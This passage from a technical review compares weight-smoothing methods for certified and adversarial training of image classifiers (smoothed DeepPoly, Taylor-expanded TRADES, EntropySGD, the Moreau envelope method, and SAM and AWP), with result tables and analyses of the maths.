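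The last row uses α-CROWN, a relaxation that adjusts the slope of each unit's lower line to tighten the final bound. Balauca and colleagues treat the result as non-differentiable, which rules out training with ordinary gradient descent. PGPE can still train with α-CROWN because it uses only the value of the bound. Accuracy was just 0.15 points higher than with DeepPoly, or 15 test images, while the computation per epoch rose from 1.73 to 5.86 GPU-hours.

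### First-order training of larger networks

On larger networks, the main methods competing with smoothed DeepPoly combine IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss on attacked inputs and the IBP loss. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked input. Neither minimises a true upper bound on the robust loss, so any guarantee comes from verifying the trained network. Balauca and colleagues tuned these competing methods extensively on the same networks and reported the methods' best results.

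| Dataset and radius | Network | IBP | Best rival | DeepPoly, plain | DeepPoly, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 95.82 | 96.28 (SABR) | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5-L | — | 97.17 (MTL-IBP) | — | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 45.36 | 53.81 (MTL-IBP) | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5-L | — | 56.36 (MTL-IBP) | — | 59.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 | 13.92 | 18.07 (MTL-IBP) | — | 19.73 |

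Smoothed DeepPoly had the highest certified accuracy in every row. It was also the most accurate on unaltered images, at 67.88% for CNN5 on CIFAR-10 compared with 67.03% for MTL-IBP and 65.43% for plain DeepPoly.

Smoothing explains only part of smoothed DeepPoly's lead over IBP. On CIFAR-10 with CNN5, plain DeepPoly already beat IBP by 7.8 points, and smoothing added another 1.75 points. The paradox was therefore absent on this network even without smoothing. There are no plain DeepPoly results for CNN5-L or TinyImageNet, so the contribution of smoothing there is unknown.

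On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, RGS improved DeepPoly by 4.4 points on CNN3 and by 1.75 points on the deeper CNN5. This comparison doesn't support the claim by Balauca and colleagues that the advantages of smoothing grow with network depth. Tight bounds plausibly do matter more in deep networks, though, because the errors of loose bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

The results give one figure for each method and no measure of variation between runs. For comparison, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CNN7 six times at 2/255 with CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP. The 95% confidence interval for mean certified accuracy was ±0.25 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for the difference between two single runs. If CNN5 is similarly stable, chance is unlikely to explain the 1.75-point gain from smoothing. The 1.1-point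 lead over MTL-IBP is less secure, since some methods varied more in De Palma's tests.

### Larger networks and larger attacks

Smoothed DeepPoly does not match the best results from larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 63.24% for a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP without smoothing, 3.9 points above their own best result, on CNN5-L. The true gap may be larger. The CNN7 they list has a clean accuracy of 78.82%, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give its certified accuracy as 64.41%. They list 63.24% for an earlier MTL-IBP network with a clean accuracy of 80.11%.

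At larger radii, smoothed DeepPoly lost even on the same network. The table gives certified accuracy for CNN5.

| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 87.71 | 29.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 88.68 | 29.62 |
| DeepPoly, RGS | 87.04 | 25.25 |
| DeepPoly, RGS, starting from the IBP network | 88.69 | 29.25 |

Balauca and colleagues suggest that a larger radius leaves more units whose input can have either sign, which makes certification much harder. IBP penalises such networks heavily enough to keep them certifiable, but DeepPoly may not.

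However, difficulty of certification cannot explain most of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. The smoothed DeepPoly network withstood attacks on only 25.93% of images, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 0.7 percentage points more. The IBP network withstood attacks on 29.14%, so the weights from DeepPoly training were less robust as well as harder to certify.

Starting from the trained IBP network avoided most of this loss. Further training with smoothed DeepPoly added 1.0 point on MNIST but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10. No run continued from the same weights with plain DeepPoly, so the gain on MNIST could come from the tighter bound, the noise or the additional training.

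### What DeepPoly costs and what smoothing adds

Smoothing with $m=2$ doubles the computation needed for training, because each step computes two gradients. DeepPoly accounts for most of the computation. The next table gives estimates for complete training runs of CNN5 on CIFAR-10, using Nvidia L4 GPUs.

| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| IBP | 1 |
| MTL-IBP | 3.2 |
| DeepPoly, plain | about 180 |
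| DeepPoly, RGS | about 350 |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | about 7,200 |

The first two figures are reported training times. The RGS figure is 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch times 160 epochs. Balauca and colleagues do not list a training time for plain DeepPoly, so its figure is estimated as half the RGS figure. The PGPE figure is their estimate of 48 GPU-hours per epoch times an assumed 150 epochs.

By this estimate, smoothed DeepPoly took about 110 times as much computation as MTL-IBP and had 1.1 points higher certified accuracy. On the wider CNN5-L, an epoch took 4.4 GPU-hours on the more powerful A100 GPUs, or about 700 GPU-hours for the full schedule. De Palma's training runs on CIFAR-10, with IBP-based methods and the much larger CNN7, took roughly five hours each on one GPU. For a given amount of computation, training a larger network with interval bounds gives higher certified accuracy.

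None of the experiments compares plain and smoothed DeepPoly with equal computation. Both trained for the same number of epochs, but the smoothed version computed twice as many gradients, so some of its advantage could in principle come from the extra computation. A fair control would train plain DeepPoly for twice as many epochs or with twice as many examples per step. Computing its gradient twice at the same weights on the same minibatch wouldn't help, because the two gradients would be identical.

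A simpler control would use RGS with $m=1$, which requires the same amount of computation as plain DeepPoly. If this control kept most of the 1.75-point gain, the noise itself would be the likely cause. Balauca and colleagues did not report this test, but the 14-point gain on CNN3-tiny is hard to attribute to doubled computation alone.

### Where the record stands

Since Balauca and colleagues published their work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial training have still produced the strongest results. The table compares their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 with that of smoothed DeepPoly.

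| Method | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RGS | CNN5-L | 72.64 | 59.34 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| CC-Dist | CNN7 | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| AD-CERT | CNN7 | 79.21 | 65.08 |

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which first trains a teacher network adversarially. A student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked inputs, while an IBP loss keeps the student certifiable. CC-Dist, by De Palma, also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but its student learns to imitate the teacher's internal features. None of the CNN7 methods in the table uses weight smoothing.

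The two retuned results come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched automatically over all the main hyperparameters. Tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP from 57.11% in earlier work to 60.94%, a bigger gain than smoothing gave DeepPoly on CNN5. Retuned IBP reached 55.99%, so the tighter relaxation beat the looser one at this radius without any noise. This suggests that poor tuning had exaggerated the paradox.

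The same search showed that tight bounds help more at small perturbation radii. During training, CROWN-IBP can gradually shift weight from its tighter bound to plain IBP. The best configurations kept more weight on the tighter bound at a radius of 2/255 but moved almost entirely to IBP at 8/255. This agrees with the results for smoothed DeepPoly, which did well at small radii and poorly at large ones.

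At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% with retuned IBP, the oldest and loosest method, while the best result for these networks is 35.84%, from AD-CERT. SortNet, an architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input, reaches 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. If so, making a tight relaxation easier to optimise would not remove them.

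These records are probably somewhat optimistic because researchers in this field often choose hyperparameters using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments for the sake of comparison. When they used separate validation images instead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method they tested did worse.

Nobody has yet shown how well smoothed DeepPoly works on CNN7. Balauca and colleagues think DeepPoly requires too much computation for a network of that size, even without smoothing. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several units jointly instead of one at a time, are tighter still. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they can give exact bounds if a moderate number of specially designed units are added to the network, while single-unit relaxations cannot. It proposes developing training methods for multi-neuron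 relaxations. PGPE could in principle train with these bounds, but Balauca and colleagues expect that the computation required would limit this to small networks, such as those in aircraft control or embedded medical devices.

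## Results in adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the robust loss, and the jumps in this bound are probably small. Smoothing them is therefore less important than in certified training with DeepPoly, and the main potential benefit is less robust overfitting. Researchers have mostly tested substitutes for sampled weight noise, either penalties that imitate its effect or averages over weights already produced during training.

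### Replacing the noise with a Taylor expansion

The main study of weight noise in this setting is by Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*. They start from TRADES, which adds two terms: the loss on clean inputs, and a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Smoothing this objective over Gaussian noise $z$ gives

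$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\ell(\theta+z, x, y) + 6\max_{x'} D\big(f_{\theta+z}(x),\, f_{\theta+z}(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The factor 6 is a common choice for TRADES. Because the noise is small, they compute the clean loss at the clean weights.

For each minibatch, Jin and colleagues draw one noise vector with $\sigma = 0.01$ and run a ten-step PGD attack against the noisy network. The weight update itself needs no noisy copies. It relies on the expansion

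$$f_{\theta+z}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + \nabla f_\theta(x)^\top z + \tfrac12 z^\top \nabla^2 f_\theta(x)\, z,$$

with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. They expand the output on the attacked input in the same way, compare the two expansions term by term, and add up the comparisons. The zeroth-order term compares the outputs and is almost the same as TRADES. The first-order term compares the gradients, so it penalises a network whose outputs on clean and attacked inputs respond differently to a change in the weights. The second-order term compares the second derivatives.

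A squared difference shows what an exact calculation would give. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the difference between the two outputs, with a single output for simplicity. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\Delta(\theta+z)^2\big] = \Delta^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla\Delta\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\Delta\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2\Delta) + O(\sigma^4).$$

The squared gradient difference appears here, as in their first-order term. But the curvature also appears at the same order, multiplied by $\Delta$, and comparing the terms separately omits this product. The squared difference in second derivatives appears only at order $\sigma^4$. In training, the two added terms have weights $\eta$ and $\eta/2$, which Jin and colleagues tune by experiment, so the objective no longer corresponds to any noise scale.

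They justify the separate comparisons by using Jensen's inequality for convex functions to conclude that the loss of a sum is at most the sum of the losses. But Jensen's inequality applies to averages, and the claim fails for sums in general. For example, the square function is convex, but $(1+1)^2 = 4$ is more than $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. They also simplify the gradient comparison by adding up differences across each unit's weights, which allows positive and negative differences to cancel. The added terms are best seen as penalties inspired by weight noise, and they are not guaranteed to bound the smoothed loss.

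A Taylor expansion also cannot smooth out a kink, because it uses derivatives at a single point. For the loss $|\theta|$ at $\theta = 0.05$, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the expansion gives an average of 0.050 under symmetric noise. The true average for $\sigma = 0.1$ is 0.090, because some noisy weights fall on the other side of the kink. The method may favour flatter regions, but it does not make the robust loss smooth.

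### Accuracy under attack

The table gives results for WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation, a form of worst-case weight perturbation. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65 | 56.68 | 53.0 |
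| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, first-order term | 85.51 | 58.34 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, both terms | 85.98 | 58.47 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.17 | 59.64 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP, both terms | 86.12 | 61.45 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22 | 32.11 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, first-order term | 63.01 | 33.26 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, both terms | 62.93 | 33.36 | 27.9 |
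| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 60.38 | 34.09 | 28.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP, both terms | 64.71 | 35.73 | 30.2 |

Using both terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points. Methods that improve one often reduce the other. Most of the gain in robustness came from the first-order term.

Gains were less consistent on other architectures. On CIFAR-10, adding both terms to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 47.8% for MobileNetV2, but only from 44.3% to 44.4% for VGG16. For an 18-layer network under $\ell_2$ attacks, adding the terms to TRADES with AWP raised accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. The terms also improved the same network's accuracy against PGD attacks generated on a different network, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on SVHN.

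Adding both extra terms to TRADES makes each epoch take 42% longer and roughly doubles memory use. On an A100 GPU, an epoch of TRADES took 1,666 seconds and used 12.9 GB. The first-order term raised these figures to 2,161 seconds and 20.6 GB, and both terms together raised them to 2,362 seconds and 26.4 GB.

Sampling could have required as little computation. A TRADES update with a ten-step attack takes about 12 passes, ten for the attack and one each for the clean and attacked inputs. Using three noisy copies of the weights that share one attack would raise this to about 16 passes, or a third more time. Running the copies one after another would require little extra memory.

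### Missing controls

Jin and colleagues did not train a network with sampled noise alone, so it is unclear whether the Taylor terms improve on ordinary weight smoothing. They also did not test TRADES with noise in the attack but without the Taylor terms. The gain could come from the noise, the Taylor terms or both.

The choice of $\eta$ adds some uncertainty. On an 18-layer network trained with both terms, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.4, 49.7, 50.3, 48.9 and 49.6% for $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.4. The pattern is irregular, and neighbouring settings differ by as much as the gains in the main table. They chose $\eta = 0.2$ from these results. They also report the highest robustness over about 37 checkpoints per run, which tends to inflate every method's score and hides any robust overfitting at the end of training. Standard deviations over three runs were below 0.4 points, so chance alone probably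 does not explain the gains on the wide network.

Jin and colleagues plot the loss around a test image as the input changes along two directions, the sign of a gradient and a random vector of 1s and −1s, while the weights stay fixed. The loss is visibly flatter than with TRADES, but the plots don't test their conclusion that the method finds flatter minima in weight space. That would need a measurement like that of Stutz and colleagues.

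### EntropySGD

EntropySGD averages over actual neighbouring weights but gives more influence to those with a low loss. In the form that Kanai and colleagues apply to adversarial training, it minimises

$$-\log\int \exp\Big(-L(\theta') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'.$$

Apart from a constant, EntropySGD's loss equals $-\log\mathbb{E}_z[\exp(-L(\theta+z))]$ for Gaussian noise with variance $1/\gamma$ per weight. Suppose half of the neighbouring weights have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 4. Plain smoothing averages these to 2, whereas EntropySGD gives about 0.68. EntropySGD's loss can therefore stay low despite high losses nearby, as long as enough neighbours have low ones.

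The gradient is $\gamma(\theta - \bar\theta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the weighted mean of the neighbours, so each update moves $\theta$ towards $\bar\theta$. To estimate this mean, the algorithm starts a second set of weights $\theta'$ at $\theta$ and trains it for 20 or 30 steps. At each step, it attacks the network at $\theta'$ on a new minibatch, then updates $\theta'$ using the loss gradient, a pull back towards $\theta$, and a little random noise. The running average of $\theta'$ is the estimate of $\bar\theta$. Because every inner step processes new data, an epoch takes almost the same time as in ordinary adversarial training.

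Kanai and colleagues prove that this objective is smooth for any non-negative loss if the weights stay in a bounded region. Its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\gamma I - \gamma^2\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weighted neighbours. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the upward curvature never exceeds $\gamma$, even where $L$ has a kink. Their smoothness constant, $\gamma + \gamma^2\sup\|\Sigma\|_F$, can be pessimistic because it uses the Frobenius norm, which adds up the squares of all entries. Where the loss is completely flat, $\Sigma = I/\gamma$ and this expression is about $\gamma\sqrt d$, although the true curvature is zero.

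The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation over three runs. The networks are ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, and every result uses early stopping.

| Dataset and network | Training objective | Attack | Ordinary optimiser | EntropySGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 49.2 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 53.3 ± 0.3 |
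| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | AutoAttack | 52.9 ± 0.3 | 53.4 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | PGD | 27.66 ± 0.04 | 28.69 ± 0.03 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | PGD | 53.1 ± 0.6 | 59.1 ± 0.4 |

EntropySGD helped in every row, by about one point in most and by six on SVHN. But Stutz and colleagues found that early-stopped networks were less robust with EntropySGD than with plain adversarial training, so the benefit seems to depend on the implementation or training settings.

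Better optimisation seems a more likely reason for the gain than flatter minima. Kanai and colleagues plotted the robust loss over the weights of their early-stopped networks and found that EntropySGD "does not necessarily flatten loss landscapes", though it reached a lower training loss.

They suggest that the lack of smoothness does the most harm early in training, when the learning rate is high. With AWP and TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.8% with EntropySGD throughout and 56.3% when they switched to the ordinary optimiser after 150 epochs. But the two runs also used different settings for the running average, so the switch may not account for the difference.

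In practice, the algorithm samples far less widely than its objective implies. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the Gaussian factor has a standard deviation of 5.8 per weight. At the inner learning rate of 0.1, sampling the stated distribution would require noise of about 0.45 per weight at each step, but the experiments added only about 0.00003. Apart from the randomness of the minibatches, $\theta'$ therefore descends towards a low point near $\theta$. In the limit of no noise, the inner loop minimises $L(\theta') + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$, whose minimum over $\theta'$ is the Moreau envelope of the loss.

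### The Moreau envelope method

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues built an algorithm on the Moreau envelope directly. It keeps two copies of the weights, a fast copy $w$ and a slow copy $\theta$, and minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{p}{2}\|w-\theta\|^2$$

over both. At the inner level, the algorithm holds $\theta$ fixed and trains $w$ with attacks as usual, except that each step also pulls $w$ towards $\theta$:

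$$w \leftarrow w - \lambda\big(\nabla L_{\text{attack}}(w) + p(w-\theta)\big).$$

At the outer level, it moves the slow copy part of the way towards the fast one:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta + \tau\, w.$$

If $w$ has reached the inner minimum, the gradient of the envelope at $\theta$ is $p(\theta - w)$, so the outer update is a gradient step on the envelope. Computing the pull requires no extra pass through the network, only memory for the second copy of the weights.

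The Moreau envelope of a non-convex loss is smooth only under further conditions. Xiao and colleagues assume that the loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding $\frac{C}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ for some constant $C$ makes it convex. The exact robust loss is weakly convex with $C = C_{\theta\theta}$ if the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights, because adding the quadratic makes the ordinary loss convex for every fixed input, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Taking the maximum can create kinks like the one in $|\theta|$ but not like the one in $-|\theta|$. Networks of rectified linear units can have both kinds even at a fixed input, so the assumption can fail for them.

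With $p$ greater than $C$, the inner problem has a single minimum, and this minimum depends little on any one training example. Replacing one of $N$ examples changes the average loss by a function with Lipschitz constant at most $2G/N$. The inner objective has curvature of at least $p - C$, so its minimum moves by at most

$$\frac{2G}{N(p-C)}.$$

This shift vanishes as the dataset grows, even if the loss has kinks. But the stability bound for ordinary adversarial training contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ that remains however large the dataset is. Xiao and colleagues obtain a bound of order $T^q/N$, with $q$ below 1, for the envelope method.

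The method also reduced robust overfitting in the experiments, but the theory may not explain why. If $p = 0$, the fast weights follow ordinary adversarial training and the slow weights are their moving average. This plain weight averaging did about as well in the experiments. The stability argument requires $p > C$, so it does not cover this case.

### What weight averaging does

Weight averaging can help near a kink without changing the loss. For example, when gradient descent on $|\theta|$ alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the average is 0, the exact minimum. Averaging also makes training less sensitive to individual examples. If the distance between two runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, their averages over all steps are half as far apart as their final weights. Xiao and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that, in theory, weight averaging, early stopping and cyclic learning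 rates promote stability.

In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, weight averaging lowered robust error at the end of training far less than early stopping did. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues report robust accuracy under AutoAttack for their Taylor method as 50.3% in one part of their paper and 50.8% in another. This is about one percentage point above the 49.44% they cite for weight averaging, but that result comes from a different paper, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

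A related method averages weights during training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots the loss along two random directions in weight space and finds that it fluctuates less than after ordinary PGD training. However, the plot gives each direction a fixed length regardless of the size of the network's weights, so rescaling the layers could change how flat the loss looks.

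### Why random smoothing has a weaker stability bound

Random noise also makes training more stable where the loss is not differentiable. Xing et al. (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, argue that injecting noise during training keeps the optimiser away from such points with high probability.

When two runs share the same weight noise, their gradients at a single kink differ only if the kink lies between the two noisy weights. If the runs are 0.002 apart and $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability of this is at most 0.8%, whereas without noise, runs on either side of a kink always receive different gradients. The probability that a kink separates the noisy weights falls in proportion to the distance between the runs, which is why the smoothed loss can have a finite smoothness constant $\beta$.

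In a large network, though, the constant is too big for the usual stability bound to be informative. Suppose the learning rate at step $t$ is $c/t$. On a non-convex loss, the standard argument allows each step to multiply the distance between two runs by $1 + \beta c/t$. Over $T$ steps these factors multiply to about $T^{\beta c}$, and the bound is of order

$$\frac{T^{\beta c}}{N}.$$

For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $u$, $\beta = G\sqrt d/u$. Keeping the exponent at one half then requires

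$$c = \frac{u}{2G\sqrt d}.$$

With 10 million weights and $u = 3.2$, or about 0.001 per weight, this is roughly $0.0005/G$. Gradients have length at most $G$, so in 100,000 steps the weights can move a total distance of about 0.006, which is about 500 times shorter than a typical noise vector. If training had to move the weights a distance of 10, the exponent would be over 800 and the bound would be useless.

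Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ gives nearly the same result, since its smoothness constant is still about $800G$. The Moreau envelope's constant depends on $p$ and $C$ instead, with no explicit factor of $\sqrt d$.

A finer argument might improve the bound for random noise. If the robust loss is weakly convex, averaging keeps its downward curvature below $C$. For learning rates below about $2/\beta$, only this downward curvature can drive two runs apart, so $C$ would replace $\beta$ in the exponent. The factor $\sqrt d$ would then limit the learning rate, here to about $0.002/G$. This argument assumes exact gradients of the smoothed loss, which sampling does not provide.

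### Cost and guarantees compared

The next table compares these methods with plain weight smoothing, using one noisy copy and a fresh attack per step.

| Method | What it averages | Extra computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight smoothing, $m=1$ | The loss at random nearby weights | None | Smooth for Lipschitz losses, with constant $G\sqrt d/u$ for a uniform ball |
| Taylor method | Gaussian noise in principle, replaced by penalties at the current weights | 30 to 42% more time, 60 to 105% more memory | None |
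| EntropySGD | Nearby weights, favouring those with low loss | Almost none per epoch | Smooth for non-negative losses on a bounded region |
| Moreau envelope method | Successive fast weights, while a pull keeps them close | Almost none, apart from a second copy of the weights | Stability bound of order $T^q/N$ for weakly convex losses |

EntropySGD and the envelope method avoid extra passes because their inner steps are ordinary training steps on new minibatches. However, they update the slow weights less often, and EntropySGD does so only once every 20 or 30 gradients. The theoretical guarantees for both methods apply to idealised versions, since in practice EntropySGD samples with very little noise and the envelope method never minimises its inner problem exactly.

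### Recent work with random weights

Newer papers still use the idea of random weights but do not test plain weight smoothing. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) derive a PAC-Bayes bound for robust error that allows the weights to be correlated, whereas earlier bounds treated them as independent. They then penalise this correlation, which they estimate from the network's activations. The method improved robustness both alone and combined with other forms of adversarial training, on networks including vision transformers. However, it adds a penalty to the loss instead of averaging the loss over sampled noise, so it does not test smoothing.

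Jacobson and colleagues sample weight noise to train a network that keeps working when its weights are corrupted, as might happen on low-power hardware. They found that an over-regularised form of the noisy objective generalised best to such corruption. This result does not imply resistance to adversarial inputs. An older defence, *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018), uses noise against adversarial attacks but makes the randomness trainable instead of smoothing at a chosen noise scale.

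Plain weight smoothing does not appear to have been tested on its own at large scale in adversarial training. The basic experiment would add little compute, because an update using one noisy copy of the weights and a fresh attack takes no more passes than an ordinary update. It would need runs at several noise scales, including zero, with AutoAttack results at both the best checkpoint and the end of training. Comparing these results would show whether the noise improves the network or only delays overfitting.

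## Random noise compared with worst-case weight perturbation

The main alternative to weight smoothing is to minimize the loss under the most harmful small change to the weights, rather than the average loss over random changes. Researchers have tested this worst-case approach much more widely, including in adversarial training.

### One step towards the worst weights

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for ordinary training. It minimises the largest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

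$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v).$$

Finding the worst change $v$ exactly is infeasible in a large network. SAM treats the loss near $\theta$ as linear, in which case the worst change points along the gradient:

$$v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

It then computes the gradient at $\theta+v$ and uses it to update $\theta$. This update ignores that $v$ depends on $\theta$. Foret and colleagues expected that correcting for this would help, but in a first experiment the correction made the results worse.

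Each SAM update needs two gradients, computed one after the other, so training takes twice as long. Foret and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training twice as many epochs, and SAM still lowered the error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. Some later variants need less computation. For example, *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) guides the perturbation with an exponential moving average, which removes the extra backward pass.

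Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), by Wu and colleagues, applies almost the same idea to the robust loss. It limits the change in each layer $l$ to a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's norm, $\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|$, so rescaling the layers does not affect the relative size of the perturbation. One update has three steps:

1. Run the inner attack on the clean weights.
2. Hold the attacked inputs fixed and move each layer's weights along the gradient, within the limit, to raise the loss.
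3. Compute the gradient at these perturbed weights and use it to update the clean ones.

With a ten-step attack, adding the search for a worst-case weight perturbation takes 12 passes instead of 11, and Wu and colleagues report about 8% more training time. The attacked inputs may no longer be the worst ones once the weights have changed, but alternating between the input and weight searches two or three times improved robustness only slightly.

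### How much longer random noise must be

Near a minimum of a smooth loss with Hessian $H$, the expansion behind the trace penalty also gives the effect of changing the $d$ weights by a fixed length $r$. The average rise in loss over random directions and the worst-case rise are about

$$\frac{r^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. To raise the loss by as much as the worst case, random noise must be longer by a factor of $\sqrt{d\,\lambda_{\max}/\mathrm{tr}(H)}$.

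For example, suppose a network has 10 million weights and its Hessian has a trace of 2,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 200. A worst-case change of length 0.05 raises the loss by 0.25, but a random change of the same length raises it by 0.00000025. To match the worst-case increase, random noise would have to be 1,000 times as long, which corresponds to $\sigma = 0.016$ per weight. When Li and colleagues perturbed a trained ResNet-18, random noise had to be roughly 100 times as long as a worst-case change to raise the loss by the same amount.

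The difference between random and worst-case perturbations is larger away from a minimum. There, a worst-case perturbation of size $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$, so SAM also penalises steep slopes. Random noise has no such first-order effect on a smooth loss, because moves up and down the slope cancel on average.

However, the one-step rule does not always target the largest eigenvalue. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that SAM favours minima with a small $\lambda_{\max}$ when it uses full-batch gradients, but favours a small trace, as random noise does, when it uses one example per step. The paper illustrates this with a loss in which each example has curvature along only one direction. The largest eigenvalue of each example's Hessian then equals its trace, and averaging over examples gives the trace for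 the whole loss. The proofs assume a small $\rho$ and a loss with four continuous derivatives, so they do not cover losses with kinks.

The generalisation bounds used to justify SAM and AWP contain the average loss over random weight changes. Foret and colleagues and Wu and colleagues replace this average with the maximum, which is at least as large. Wen, Ma and Li point out that the theory therefore supports minimising the average directly.

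### Worst-case perturbation does not remove kinks

Random noise rounds off a kink, but taking the maximum over nearby weights leaves it in place. For the loss $|\theta|$,

$$\max_{|v|\le\rho}|\theta+v| = |\theta|+\rho,$$

which has the same kink as before. Worst-case perturbation can even create kinks. The parabola $100\theta^2$ becomes $100(|\theta|+\rho)^2$, and for $\rho=0.05$ its slope jumps from −10 to 10 at zero. At a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent on this loss keeps bouncing across zero in steps of about 0.01. Gaussian noise would only add a constant to the parabola, so gradient descent would converge.

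Worst-case perturbation also leaves jumps in the loss. The one-neuron DeepPoly bound equals 1 for $w\le0$ and $w$ for $w>0$, so it jumps from 1 to 0 at $w=0$. Its maximum within a distance of 0.1 still jumps, from 1 to 0.2 at $w=0.1$. SAM and AWP are therefore ways to find flatter minima, but they cannot replace weight smoothing when the aim is a loss with a well-behaved gradient.

### Results in adversarial training

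Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255 and compared random and worst-case weight perturbations over a wide range of sizes. Their comparison is the most direct test of plain weight noise in adversarial training.

AWP with $\gamma=0.005$ raised the best robust accuracy during training from 52.79% to 55.39%. Random noise barely changed robustness for $\gamma$ up to 0.3, and it flattened the weight landscape only when $\gamma$ was at least 0.6. Noise that large also made the network hard to train, so robust accuracy fell on the training set and then on the test set. Random noise made the landscape about as flat as AWP did only at $\gamma=1$, where the noise in each layer was as large as the weights and 200 times the size of AWP's perturbation.

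AWP also greatly reduced robust overfitting. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | Plain, best | Plain, end | AWP, best | AWP, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last epochs from 8.4 points to 0.7. Unlike early stopping, it also improved the best result. On wide residual networks, adding AWP to five training methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 3.1 points.

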